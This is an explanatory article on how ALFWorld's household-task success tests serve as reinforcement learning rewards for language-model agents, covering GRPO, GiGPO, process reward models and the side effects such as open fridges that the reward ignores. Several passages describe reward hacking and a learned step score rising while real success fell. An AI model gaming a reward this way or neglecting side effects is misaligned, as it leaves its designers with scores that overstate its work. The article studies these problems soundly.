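# Household benchmark success tests as reinforcement learning rewards for language-model agents

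## ALFWorld and its test of success

ALFWorld is a collection of text-based games about household chores. The player, normally an AI program, reads short descriptions of a simulated home and types commands to find an object, sometimes heat or wash it, and put it somewhere. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) introduced the games in *ALFWorld* as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. Every game automatically checks whether the state of the simulated home meets a formal condition, such as "a hot egg is on a countertop", and the player succeeds when it does.

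Since about 2024, researchers have also used the test for training. They have a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) play the games many times, and they adjust it so that behavior that led to success becomes more likely. This is reinforcement learning, with the test of success supplying the reward. Omissions in the test matter more when it is used this way. A test that ignores an open fridge gives an incomplete score, but when that test supplies the reward, training also has no basis for favoring an agent that shuts the door. Whether models then acquire a lasting habit of leaving such things undone is a separate, empirical question.

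### The games

ALFWorld combines *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark for agents that carry out household instructions in a three-dimensional simulator, with TextWorld, an engine for text adventure games. In ALFRED, agents see images and issue small physical commands such as "move ahead" or "rotate left". Shridhar and colleagues rebuilt ALFRED's scenes as TextWorld games, so every scene has a visual version and a matching text version. They kept six types of task and dropped those that involve slicing things or using portable containers such as bowls.

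| Task type | Example | Training games | Seen test games | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | examine a book under the lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | clean the knife and put it in the drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | put a cool bottle on the countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
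| Pick Two & Place | put two pencils in the drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The simulator has 120 rooms, split evenly among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. A "seen" test game repeats a training task in the same room, but with different numbers of objects in different places. An "unseen" test game takes place in a room the agent never trained in.

Each game opens with a list of the room's receptacles, ALFWorld's word for anything that can hold an object. The kitchen in a sample prompt from *StateAct* (2024) has 29 of them, including thirteen cabinets, four stove burners, a fridge, a microwave and one countertop. The list does not include portable objects, so to find an apple the player has to search one receptacle after another, opening any that are closed.

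The player has eleven kinds of command: go to a receptacle, take an object, put it down, open, close, switch something on, heat, cool, clean, examine, and check what it is carrying. The commands are coarse. "Heat", for example, covers both putting an object into a microwave and starting it. The game returns a stock sentence after each command, or "Nothing happens" if the command fails or changes nothing. The text version has almost no physics, so a large pot fits into a small microwave. Shridhar and colleagues limited each attempt to 50 steps.

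*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes what a typical recent trained agent receives at each step: the task, its last two observations and actions, the current observation, and the admissible-action list, which contains every command that would work at that moment. With this list, the agent doesn't have to guess the game's grammar. The list can also reveal where objects are, since "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears only when that bowl is in cabinet 4.

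### How a game stores its state

A symbolic description of the room underlies the sentences on the screen. It is written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers use to write down planning problems. Helmert's *An Introduction to PDDL* lists the parts of such a problem: the objects, the predicates (properties that can be true or false of the objects), the initial state, the goal, and the actions that change the state. A state is the set of statements that are true at a given moment. TextWorld's source code defines a state this way, and defines an action by the statements that must be true before it and those that are true after it.

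In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, four statements make up the state: the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave is openable. The command to open the microwave replaces "closed" with "open" and leaves the other three statements unchanged, because an action changes only what its definition lists.

Wong, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance*, print a complete PDDL description of the ALFRED households, which makes it possible to follow an egg through a game. Their microwave action has two main requirements, that the agent is standing at a microwave and that it is holding the object. Its only effect is to add the statement `isHot` for that object. Their put action requires the agent to stand at a receptacle with the object in hand, and afterwards the object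 is in the receptacle and the hand is empty. (Wong and colleagues wrote the put action themselves. A language model proposed the microwave action, and their system kept it because it worked in the simulator, so ALFWorld's own rule may well be more elaborate.)

The predicate `isHot` records whether an object has been heated, not its current temperature. In the version of the ALFRED description that *SCOPE* (2026) uses, a comment explains the predicate by what "has been" done to the object, and in Wong and colleagues' version no action ever removes it. An egg microwaved once therefore counts as hot for the rest of the game.

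### The goal predicate

In a Heat & Place game the player reads one of two instructions, which ALFWorld fills in from templates with equal probability: "put a hot egg in countertop" or "heat some egg and put it in countertop". Both correspond to the same goal predicate, a formal true-or-false condition on the state of the simulated home that defines success. With the predicates from Wong and colleagues' description, it looks like this:

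```
(exists (?o - object)
  (exists (?r - receptacle)
    (and (objectType ?o EggType)
         (receptacleType ?r CounterTopType)
         (isHot ?o)
         (inReceptacle ?o ?r))))
```

This condition holds when a hot egg is in or on a countertop.

This formula is a reconstruction, and an actual ALFWorld game file may phrase the goal differently or contain further clauses. The main reason to trust it is that Shridhar and colleagues break down a related task, "put a hot potato on the countertop", into three conditions: heating some object, putting a potato on the countertop, and doing both with the same potato. None of these concerns the rest of the kitchen. If a game file did contain an extra clause, such as one requiring every door to be shut, that item would not belong in the list of omissions below.

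The game engine checks the goal by searching the current state for a pair of objects that satisfies the formula. In a kitchen with two eggs and three countertops, there are six pairs to try, and one match is enough. If $g(s)$ is the result of the check in state $s$, then $g(s) = g(s')$ for any two states $s$ and $s'$ that agree on which objects are eggs and countertops, which are hot, and what is lying on what, even if they differ in every other respect.

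A good deal falls under "every other respect". The formula for the egg has no clause about:

- whether the cabinets, drawers and fridge that the agent opened during its search are closed again;
- whether a lamp or other device that the agent switched on is still on;
- where the other objects are, including any that the agent picked up by mistake and dropped somewhere else;
- whether the agent heated, chilled or washed anything besides the egg;
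- which egg and which countertop, since any will do;
- how many steps the agent took, or in what order.

PDDL could express most of this. The language's manual, *PDDL*, gives the example of a person who wants a briefcase and a dictionary at work but wants the paycheck, which is inside the briefcase, to stay at home. The last of the goal's three clauses requires the paycheck to be at home. Without it, a plan that carried the paycheck to work inside the briefcase would count as a solution. Clauses of this kind are frame conditions, requirements that things the task did not ask to change stay as they were. The benchmark's designers wrote the egg formula without any, which is reasonable if the purpose is to find out whether an agent can heat an egg.

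Some harms cannot be expressed in any such formula. Wong and colleagues' description has predicates for open, clean, hot, cool, switched on and sliced, but none for broken, spilled or burnt. An agent in a world like this cannot break a plate, so there are no broken plates for a goal to rule out.

### A game from start to finish

One game that Shridhar and colleagues print is set in a bathroom with 17 receptacles. The task is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub basin.

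The player starts at drawer 5, which is closed. It opens the drawer, finds a candle, and closes the drawer. It walks to the countertop, where there are two cloths, a soap bottle and another candle, and takes cloth 1. The state now has cloth 1 in the player's hand instead of on the countertop. The player cleans the cloth at the sink. This makes half of the goal true, because there is now a clean cloth, but the player is still holding it. The player walks to the bathtub basin, where a bar of soap is lying, and puts the cloth down.

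Normally the game would confirm this with a sentence such as "You put the cloth 1 in/on the bathtubbasin 1." Instead the last line is "You won!" The ninth command made the goal predicate true, which ended the game. The player never announced that it was finished. Shutting the drawer did not affect the result, at least if the goal has the same form as the egg formula, with "clean" in place of "hot".

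In a second printed game, the task is to put two remote controls in an armchair. When the player puts down the first one, it gets the usual confirmation and the game continues, because one remote control does not satisfy the goal. The engine evidently checks the goal throughout the game, without waiting for the player to say it is done.

The shortest game is on the project's web page, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues' *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*. The task is to examine an alarm clock with a desk lamp. The player goes to a desk, picks up an alarm clock, carries it to the side table where the lamp stands, and turns the lamp on. "You won!" appears while the player is still holding the clock.

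The original ALFRED benchmark also has a partial-credit score called goal-condition success, the share of a task's conditions that hold at the end of an episode (tasks have 2.55 conditions on average). For example, an agent that slices a potato and moves a slice to the countertop without heating it meets two of four conditions, so it scores 50% on goal-condition success and 0 on task success.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

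An **episode** is one attempt at a task, from the starting state until the environment ends it. ALFWorld ends an episode when the goal predicate becomes true or the steps run out. A **rollout** is the record of one episode's observations and actions, kept for use in training. Rollouts can be long for a language model. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a full ALFWorld episode as having up to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

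The **policy** is the model's rule for choosing actions. Feng and colleagues write it as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, x)$, the probability that the model produces action $a_t$ when it sees state $s_t$ and has been given task $x$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, and those numbers are what training changes. (In ALFWorld the "state" in this formula is really only the part of the room that the agent has been shown.)

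The **base model** is the language model before reinforcement learning on the household tasks. The term has a narrower meaning elsewhere, but here it includes models that have already learned to follow instructions. Chen and Chen found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, solved 18.7% of the 134 unseen games as a base model and 91.8% after training with Feng and colleagues' method. High scores need careful interpretation because Chen and Chen also wrote a fixed script that solves all 134 games.

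A **verifier** is the program that decides whether a task was completed, and so computes the reward. In mathematics training, it might compare a final answer with the correct one. In ALFWorld, it is the goal check inside the game engine. Connecting this check to a training program takes little work, because after every command the environment already returns the new text, a score, and a flag for whether the game is over (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, *ALFWorld* code repository).

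An **outcome reward** depends only on whether the episode ended in success. In the simplest version, which Feng and colleagues describe, a rollout $\tau$ gets $R(\tau) = 1$ for success and $R(\tau) = 0$ for failure. In ALFWorld success means that $g$ is true in the last state $s_T$, so

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(s_T) \text{ is true} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

By definition, $R$ leaves out everything that $g$ leaves out. An agent that puts the hot egg on the countertop in a tidy kitchen gets a reward of 1, and so does an agent that does it with nine cabinets open and a mug in the sink.

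### BUTLER, an agent that learned by imitation

Shridhar and colleagues trained the text-playing part of BUTLER, the first ALFWorld agent, to copy an expert instead of learning from this reward. The expert was a hand-written program that split each task into subgoals (find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat it, find the destination, put it down) and worked through them in order. Training used DAgger, a method in which the expert supplies the right action for each situation that comes up as the agent plays, and the agent learns to reproduce those actions. At first the expert also chose every move during play, but its share of moves fell to 1% over 50,000 episodes. The finished agent solved 40% of the seen text games and 35 to 37% of the unseen ones.

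The success test served here only to produce those percentages. BUTLER learned to copy what the expert did on the way to the goal, so it would have learned to close drawers if the expert closed them.

Shridhar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for completing a goal, but this failed. BUTLER composed its commands one token at a time, and they estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about $7 \times 10^{-44}$, so the agent had no successes, and therefore no rewards, to learn from. They also tried giving it a menu of valid commands, but agents with the menu overfitted to the training games and solved nothing in the visual version, which was the one they cared about.

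Language models mostly remove this obstacle. They can write sensible English commands before any household training, and those that play only the text version can also use the menu. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score of 18.7% is poor, but it means nearly one attempt in five already ends with "You won!", which gives reinforcement learning enough successes to reward.

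## How the success test becomes a training signal

The usual recipe for training language models on ALFWorld's success test comes from Feng and colleagues, who published it in 2025 with their code, verl-agent. Several papers from late 2026 still use their settings almost unchanged.

### One training iteration

The training program picks 16 games and opens eight copies of each, so 128 games run at once. The copies of a game are identical, including the location of every object. At each step the model reads its prompt, then writes its reasoning and a command in at most 512 tokens. In one example from Feng and colleagues, the task is to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. The model writes that the fridge is a likely place for an egg, and its first command is to go there.

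The eight attempts at a game differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. One attempt may begin at the fridge and another at a countertop. If the model always picked the most likely word, all eight attempts would be the same and there would be nothing to compare.

When the games are over, the program assigns the rewards. A rollout gets 10 if the goal predicate became true and 0 if it didn't, and it loses 0.1 for every invalid action. Counting $g$ as 1 when the goal is true and 0 otherwise, a rollout with $m$ invalid actions gets

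$$R(\tau) = 10\,g(s_T) - 0.1\,m.$$

An episode has at most 50 steps, so the penalties total at most 5 points. Any success scores higher than any failure, even a failure with no invalid actions.

The program then converts the rewards into advantages, updates the model's weights, and starts again with 16 more games. Feng and colleagues run 150 iterations, or 19,200 episodes. The 150 iterations make only 2,400 draws from the 3,553 training games, so some games never come up. With the smaller of their two models (1.5 billion parameters), an iteration takes about six minutes, so a full run takes about 15 hours.

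### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same game

A reward of 10 means little until one knows what to expect from the game in question. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict this. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers first used on mathematics problems, needs no second network, because it compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same task. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group:

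$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N) + \delta}$$

Here $N$ is 8, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose six of the eight attempts at the egg game succeed and two fail, with no invalid actions. The mean reward is 60/8 = 7.5. The successes lie 2.5 above it and the failures 7.5 below it, so the standard deviation is

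$$\sqrt{\frac{6 \times 2.5^2 + 2 \times 7.5^2}{8}} \approx 4.33.$$

Each success therefore has an advantage of 2.5/4.33 ≈ +0.58, and each failure has −7.5/4.33 ≈ −1.73. (Some software divides by 7 instead of 8 inside the square root, which gives +0.54 and −1.62.) Every action in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage, so all the commands in a successful attempt, along with the reasoning the model wrote before them, get +0.58. The formula uses only the rewards, so a success gets +0.58 whether it leaves the kitchen tidy or untidy.

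Rewarding a success with 1 instead of 10 divides the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation by 10, so the advantages stay the same. They depend only on the share $p$ of attempts that succeed. A success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
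| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome in a group produces the stronger training signal. When all eight attempts end the same way, there is no signal, and this happens often. If every game were equally hard, a model that succeeds 14.8% of the time would fail all eight attempts in 28% of groups, and one that succeeds 90.8% of the time would win all eight in 46%. Real games differ in difficulty, which makes groups with identical outcomes even more common.

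In such groups, the invalid-action penalty can give a successful attempt the same advantage as a failed one. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, but one contains a single invalid action and scores 9.9. If the program adds the penalty to the episode's total, as in the formula above, the standard deviation is only 0.033. The advantages are then +0.38 for the seven clean successes and −2.65 for the other one, exactly as if it had failed. Feng and colleagues recognize that groups with little variation can get disproportionately large updates. They also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which made almost no difference to their overall results on ALFWorld.

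### From advantages to a changed model

Training then raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers that of actions with negative advantage. Feng and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

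The ratio $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the model played the game. If $A$ is positive, raising $\rho$ increases $J$ only until $\rho$ reaches $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, if an action had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% doesn't increase $J$ any further in that iteration. This limit keeps one lucky batch of games from changing the model too much.

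The last term penalizes drift from the base model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Feng and colleagues use a low weight of 0.01, while *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* uses 0.04 for mathematics and code. This is the only term in $J$ that pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior, including behavior that doesn't affect success.

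### GiGPO: comparing actions taken in the same state

GRPO gives each rollout a single number, which is crude for an episode of up to 50 steps. In the printed egg game, the agent checks the fridge and countertop 1 before finding eggs on countertop 2. If a rollout like that succeeds, GRPO reinforces the two fruitless visits as strongly as picking up the egg. Such errors average out over enough rollouts, because useless moves also appear in failures, but eight rollouts are few.

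Feng and colleagues noticed that finished rollouts often already contain what is needed to compare actions taken from the same state. Eight attempts that start in the same room pass through many of the same states, and an agent that goes in circles visits one state several times. Their method, GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), searches the finished rollouts for these repeated states, which they call anchor states, and compares the actions that the model took at each one. The alternative is to stop at every state, try several actions and play each to the end, which would multiply the computation in the most computationally demanding part of training.

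To compare two actions one needs a value for each, and the reward arrives only at the end. GiGPO uses the discounted return, the sum of later rewards with each one shrunk according to how far off it is:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k, \qquad \gamma = 0.95.$$

An action that wins the game on the spot has a return of 10. The action before it has 9.5, and the one before that has 9.03. The step-level advantage $A^S$ then follows the same pattern as GRPO's: take the action's return, subtract the mean over all actions taken in that anchor state, and divide by their standard deviation. GiGPO adds it to the episode-level advantage $A^E$, which is the GRPO number:

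$$A = A^E + \omega A^S, \qquad \omega = 1.$$

The starting state is always an anchor state, since all eight attempts pass through it. Suppose three attempts at the egg game go straight to the right countertop and win on their sixth action. Another three try the fridge first and win on their ninth, and two start with a cabinet and never succeed. The first moves then compare as follows:

| First move | Attempts | Discounted return | $A^E$ | $A^S$ | Total |
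|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to countertop 2 | 3 | 7.74 | +0.58 | +0.75 | +1.32 |
| Go to fridge 1 | 3 | 6.63 | +0.58 | +0.40 | +0.97 |
| Go to cabinet 1 | 2 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.71 | −3.44 |

GRPO alone treats the first two moves alike. GiGPO favors the countertop because it led to a quicker win, so the discount adds a preference for speed that the reward doesn't contain.

This preference can dominate the training signal once the model is good. If all eight attempts had succeeded, four by each route, $A^E$ would be zero for every action, but $A^S$ would still be +1 for the countertop and −1 for the fridge, even though the routes differ by only three steps. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inflation in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. When they divided by each group's standard deviation, groups with small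 differences in value received signals about as large as groups with big differences. They switched to a single scale for the whole batch.

States recur often enough for the method to work. When Feng and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fewer than 35% of the distinct states occurred only once. Early in training, more than a fifth of the states appeared at least ten times because the agent kept repeating itself. By iteration 140, most groups of matching states had six to eight members, which suggests that the agent was following much the same route in all eight attempts. Finding the anchor states and doing the extra arithmetic adds about half a second to each six-minute iteration. Success rates dropped when Feng and colleagues removed either of the two advantage terms. Without the step-level term, the drop was especially large on harder tasks, such as cooling an object or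 placing two of them.

The step-level term is still noisy because it scores each action by the single continuation that followed it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues give an example from WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent had to buy a product in the color Zest and size 5X, and had already chosen the color. In one rollout it correctly selected 5X but later failed. In another it pointlessly clicked Zest again but later succeeded, so GiGPO favored clicking Zest again over selecting 5X.

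The proposed remedy, ConCal, uses the continuations of all rollouts that made the same transition between states. This raised agreement with a reference ranking of actions from 74.5% to 81.8% on WebShop, but only from 58.8% to 61.2% on ALFWorld. Even the improved method therefore often fails to identify the better of two household actions.

### Success rates from 2025 to 2026

Most of this work starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Feng and colleagues report that it scores 14.8% on ALFWorld with a plain prompt. Reflexion, a prompting method in which the model reviews its failed attempts, raised this to 42.7% without training. Training with GRPO raised it to 77.6%, slightly below PPO's 80.4%, and training with GiGPO raised it to 90.8%.

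*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported 96.1% with a curriculum, a planned order of training from easy to hard. The model starts near the end of a recorded solution to a training game, for instance with the hot egg already in hand. Each time it succeeds from its starting point at least 60% of the time, training moves that point three steps back, until the model can play most games from the beginning. In a second stage, the model explores from the normal start without the recorded solutions.

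Du and colleagues also divide credit differently, cutting each rollout in two and playing two continuations from the cut. The first part gets credit according to how often its continuations succeed, compared with continuations from the points that other attempts reached. Each continuation gets credit for doing better than the other, so if only one succeeds, it gets +1 and the other gets −1. The setup has no penalty for drifting from the base model.

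Three other systems have scored higher than the 96.1% result. Chen and colleagues had reported 97.1% for ConCal a month earlier, and *JoMoHa* (2026), also from November, reaches 97.0% by training the model together with its harness, the program that manages the model's prompts and actions. The highest and oldest of these scores is from *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Fei, Ji and colleagues reached 97.8% with Embodied Planner-R1 while allowing only 30 steps per game.

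| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Year | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no training | 2025 | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 2025 | 77.6% |
| PPO | 2025 | 80.4% |
| GiGPO | 2025 | 90.8% |
| Embodied Planner-R1 | 2025 | 97.8% |
| ConCal | 2026 | 97.1% |
| Reverse-to-forward curriculum | 2026 | 96.1% |

The last three rows are too close together to rank. Du and colleagues test on 128 games at a time, so each game changes the score by about 0.8 percentage points. Reported scores for the same method also differ by more than the gap between the leaders. Chen and colleagues list GiGPO at 94.3% rather than 90.8%, while *BLPO* (2026) lists it at 93.3% on games like those in training and 92.2% on less familiar ones. Chen and Chen's fixed script solves every unseen game, so a score near 100% is weak evidence that an agent attends to its surroundings.

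The reward has hardly changed over this period. *SHARPO* (2026) trains on a binary success reward, with 16 tasks per batch and the same 0.01 penalty on drift. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) keeps the 16 games, the eight rollouts and the binary outcome. In *G-Skill* (2026), the agent gets a positive reward only for completing the goal and a small penalty for invalid actions. The first two papers propose new ways to divide one success signal among many steps, but none of the three broadens the definition of success.

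### The same recipe in other environments

WebShop is the benchmark most often used alongside ALFWorld in these papers. The agent searches a store with 1.1 million products and buys one that fits an instruction, such as a heather-grey shirt in size 3T for under $50. The environment grades the purchase from 0 to 1 according to how well the product, its options and its price match. The common recipe converts this grade to success or failure, although the grade itself would be easy to use as a reward. Feng and colleagues give 10 for success and 0 for failure, as in ALFWorld, and *SuffiCE* (2026) gives 1 for a perfect score and 0 for anything less, so a shirt that is right except for its size earns nothing in training.

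Success rates on WebShop are lower but rise similarly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct goes from 7.8% with a plain prompt to 66.1% with GRPO and 75.2% with the better version of GiGPO. Du and colleagues reach 82.6%, and ConCal reaches 85.2%.

ScienceWorld, a text simulator in which the agent carries out science experiments, is harder. Fei and colleagues raised the same model's score there from 22.1% to 79.9%. Feng and colleagues also applied GiGPO to a model that takes images as input, which then solved 81% of small Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SuffiCE* gives partial credit in a third environment, which has 14 types of task, by using the final score between 0 and 1 as the reward.

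### Rewarding completion and nothing else

Embodied Planner-R1 uses the simplest reward of all, the outcome reward alone, with no deduction for invalid actions, no bonus for a well-formed reply and no penalty for length. It also gives the agent a "done" action it can use to end an attempt. Each update runs the model through 128 games, five times each, and computes the advantages with GRPO's formula.

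Fei and colleagues chose this reward partly to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Each extra term in a reward gives the model something else to exploit. For example, a bonus for tidy formatting can teach a model to produce tidy formatting and little else. The argument is sensible, but the paper's main experiments do not test for reward hacking. They measure task completion, performance in new rooms and invalid actions.

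When they trained an agent on ScienceWorld, invalid actions almost disappeared within 50 updates, and the average attempt shrank from 20 actions to 12.5. The reward had no term for invalid actions, but these actions use up steps, and an agent with a limited number of steps is more likely to succeed if it wastes fewer of them. Training on outcomes can therefore change behavior that the reward does not directly measure, provided that the behavior affects the chance of success.

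### Step scores learned from outcomes

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) uses a process reward model, a second network that scores each step instead of the whole attempt. Choudhury's version, AgentPRM, needs no human ratings because it learns from the results of the agent's own games.

Each round has three stages. In the first, the agent plays about 10,000 games, and the program collects all rollouts in which the agent took action $a$ after the same history $s$. It averages their discounted returns:

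$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|}\sum_{\text{rollouts in } \mathcal{G}(s,a)}\ \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

$\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of those rollouts, and $t$ is the step at which the action occurred. In the second stage, the scoring network learns to predict these averages, so it can rate actions that never appeared in any rollout. In the third, the agent proposes different replies to the same situation, the network ranks them, and training shifts the agent toward the higher-ranked ones. A penalty keeps the agent close to the previous round's version, because the network's scores are only reliable for play similar to its training data.

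Choudhury applied this to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model that had already learned from example games. Its success rate on unseen games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1% over three rounds. When the agent also generated 16 replies at each step and used the highest-scoring one, it reached 91.0%.

All the information in these scores comes from the success test, though they look like a richer standard. The network learns only which steps tend to lead to "You won!", so if two actions lead to success equally often and equally fast, $\hat{Q}$ is the same for both, whatever else they do to the room.

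The network also adds error because it only estimates the averages. Choudhury tracked both the learned score and the agent's real success rate in the games during a long training run. After about 400 steps, the success rate began to fall from 82%, eventually reaching 70%, while the learned score kept rising. Choudhury trained several networks on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when this happened, but all the scores rose together.

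This supports Fei and colleagues' preference for the plain completion test. The game engine checks the goal exactly, so an agent cannot be rewarded for reaching a state that doesn't meet it. This keeps the reward consistent with the goal predicate, but it doesn't make the predicate a better measure of a well-kept kitchen.

Choudhury also built a variant, InversePRM, that doesn't use the success test for training. It learns to score moves by distinguishing an expert agent's moves from the learner's, using 10,000 games that the expert played. After two rounds the learner solved 86.6% of unseen games, close to the expert's 91.0%, while a model that only imitated the expert solved 63.4%. Such a score could in principle reward shutting a drawer, if the expert did so and the learner did not. For InversePRM, Choudhury reports success rates and numbers of actions, but not the state of the rooms afterwards.

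## Side effects that the reward does not register

Whether an agent leaves a kitchen in good order depends on which changes count against the agent. A **side effect** is a change to the environment that is not part of the task. A **frame condition**, like the clause that required the paycheck to stay at home, forbids such changes.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) pairs a postcondition, which requires the changes the task asked for, with a frame condition, which rules out other changes. An agent that puts a hot egg on the countertop but leaves the fridge open satisfies only the postcondition, and an agent that does nothing satisfies only the frame condition. ALFWorld's egg formula contains only a postcondition, so it does not detect the open fridge.

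The word "frame" comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A formal description of an action has to specify what the action leaves unchanged, and there is far too much to list. PDDL avoids the list by treating whatever an action's definition doesn't mention as unchanged. Goals have the opposite default, so a goal that doesn't mention the fridge can be met with the fridge in any state.

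Since a state is a set of true statements, side effects have a fairly exact definition. Let $s_0$ be the state at the start of an episode and $s_T$ the state at the end. The set

$$\Delta = (s_T \setminus s_0) \cup (s_0 \setminus s_T)$$

contains every statement that became true or stopped being true. Remove the changes that the task asked for, and those that nobody cares about, such as where the agent is standing. (Abrich similarly disregards record numbers and timestamps.) The rest are side effects. A drawer that the agent opens and later closes does not count, because the comparison covers only the start and the end.

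### Two printed games

Feng and colleagues print one complete game played by a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model they trained with GiGPO. The task is "heat some egg and put it in countertop".

| Step | Command | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to fridge 1 | |
| 2 | open fridge 1 | the fridge is open |
| 3 | go to countertop 1 | |
| 4 | go to countertop 2 | |
| 5 | take egg 1 from countertop 2 | the egg has left countertop 2 |
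| 6 | go to microwave 1 | |
| 7 | open microwave 1 | the microwave is open |
| 8 | heat egg 1 with microwave 1 | the egg is hot |
| 9 | go to countertop 1 | |
| 10 | move egg 1 to countertop 1 | the egg is on countertop 1 |

The transcript stops after the tenth command, presumably because a hot egg was then on a countertop, which ended the game. The two open doors are side effects. A strict reader could also count the egg's new place as one, because the task required the egg to be on a countertop and it had started on countertop 2.

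The model reasonably opens the fridge during its search but finds only a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato. It writes out its reasoning before every command but never mentions closing anything in the ten passages. At step 4 it considers returning to the fridge, but only to look for an egg it might have missed.

The prompt includes only two steps of history, which makes it hard for the agent to tidy up later. From step 6 onward, that history no longer includes the open fridge. The agent can't count on remembering at the end which doors it left open, so the practical time to shut the fridge is at step 3, before walking away.

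In the bathroom game shown in Shridhar and colleagues' paper, by contrast, the player closed the drawer after searching it, so the only lasting changes are the clean cloth in the bathtub basin and the player's position.

This contrast is between two single games in different rooms, and Shridhar and colleagues don't identify the player in theirs. One example of each kind doesn't show how often trained agents leave doors open, or whether training contributed, since the base model might have left the same fridge open.

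### Why a side effect can go unregistered

Leaving a fridge open does not affect the reward because the goal has no clause about it. The game state almost certainly records whether the fridge is open. The PDDL description of ALFRED in *SCOPE* has a predicate `opened`, which the open action makes true and the close action makes false, and ALFWorld has commands for both actions. The agent can therefore close the fridge, and the game engine could check whether it did. Similarly, the agent can put back a mug that it carried to the sink, and the engine could check this because the state includes the location of every object.

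ALFWorld does not simulate food spoilage. Shridhar and colleagues describe an engine in which the state changes through rules that correspond to the player's commands. Time alone changes nothing, so a potato left in an open fridge is the same forty steps later. Even if the reward compared the whole final state with the initial one, the only difference would be the open door. A designer who wanted to discourage letting food spoil would have to penalize leaving the door open as a proxy.

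Leaving a door open has one effect in the game, and it helps the agent. When the player arrives at a closed receptacle, the game reports only that it is closed, but at an open one it lists the contents. An agent that leaves the fridge open can therefore check it again without using a command to open it. Trial and error thus gives the agent a small incentive to leave doors open and none to close them.

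The reward doesn't register a microwave left running because no command in the text game can produce that state. In ALFRED's visual simulator, switching an object on and switching it off are separate actions, so an agent could leave the microwave on. The text game has a single heat command, so the agent can't walk away partway through. Washing is similar, since the visual version involves a faucet but the text command has no separate step for turning the water on or off.

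Two descriptions of the rules support this reading. The microwave action that Wong and colleagues print only makes the object hot. Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, trained language models to stand in for text environments and wrote out ALFWorld's rules for them. Under those rules, heating works with the microwave closed, and the command for turning things on works on objects such as lamps but not on receptacles such as the microwave. Neither description is ALFWorld's own rule file, but both fit the printed egg game, in which the agent heats the egg with one command and then carries it off without having to take it out of the microwave.

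An agent can turn on the wrong lamp and may not be able to turn it off again. The responses that Shridhar and colleagues list include one for turning an object on but none for turning it off.

| Side effect | Can it happen in the text game? | What the reward would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge left open | Yes | A clause about doors |
| Mug left in the sink | Yes | A clause about other objects |
| Food spoils in the open fridge | No, food never changes by itself | Food that changes over time, and a clause about it |
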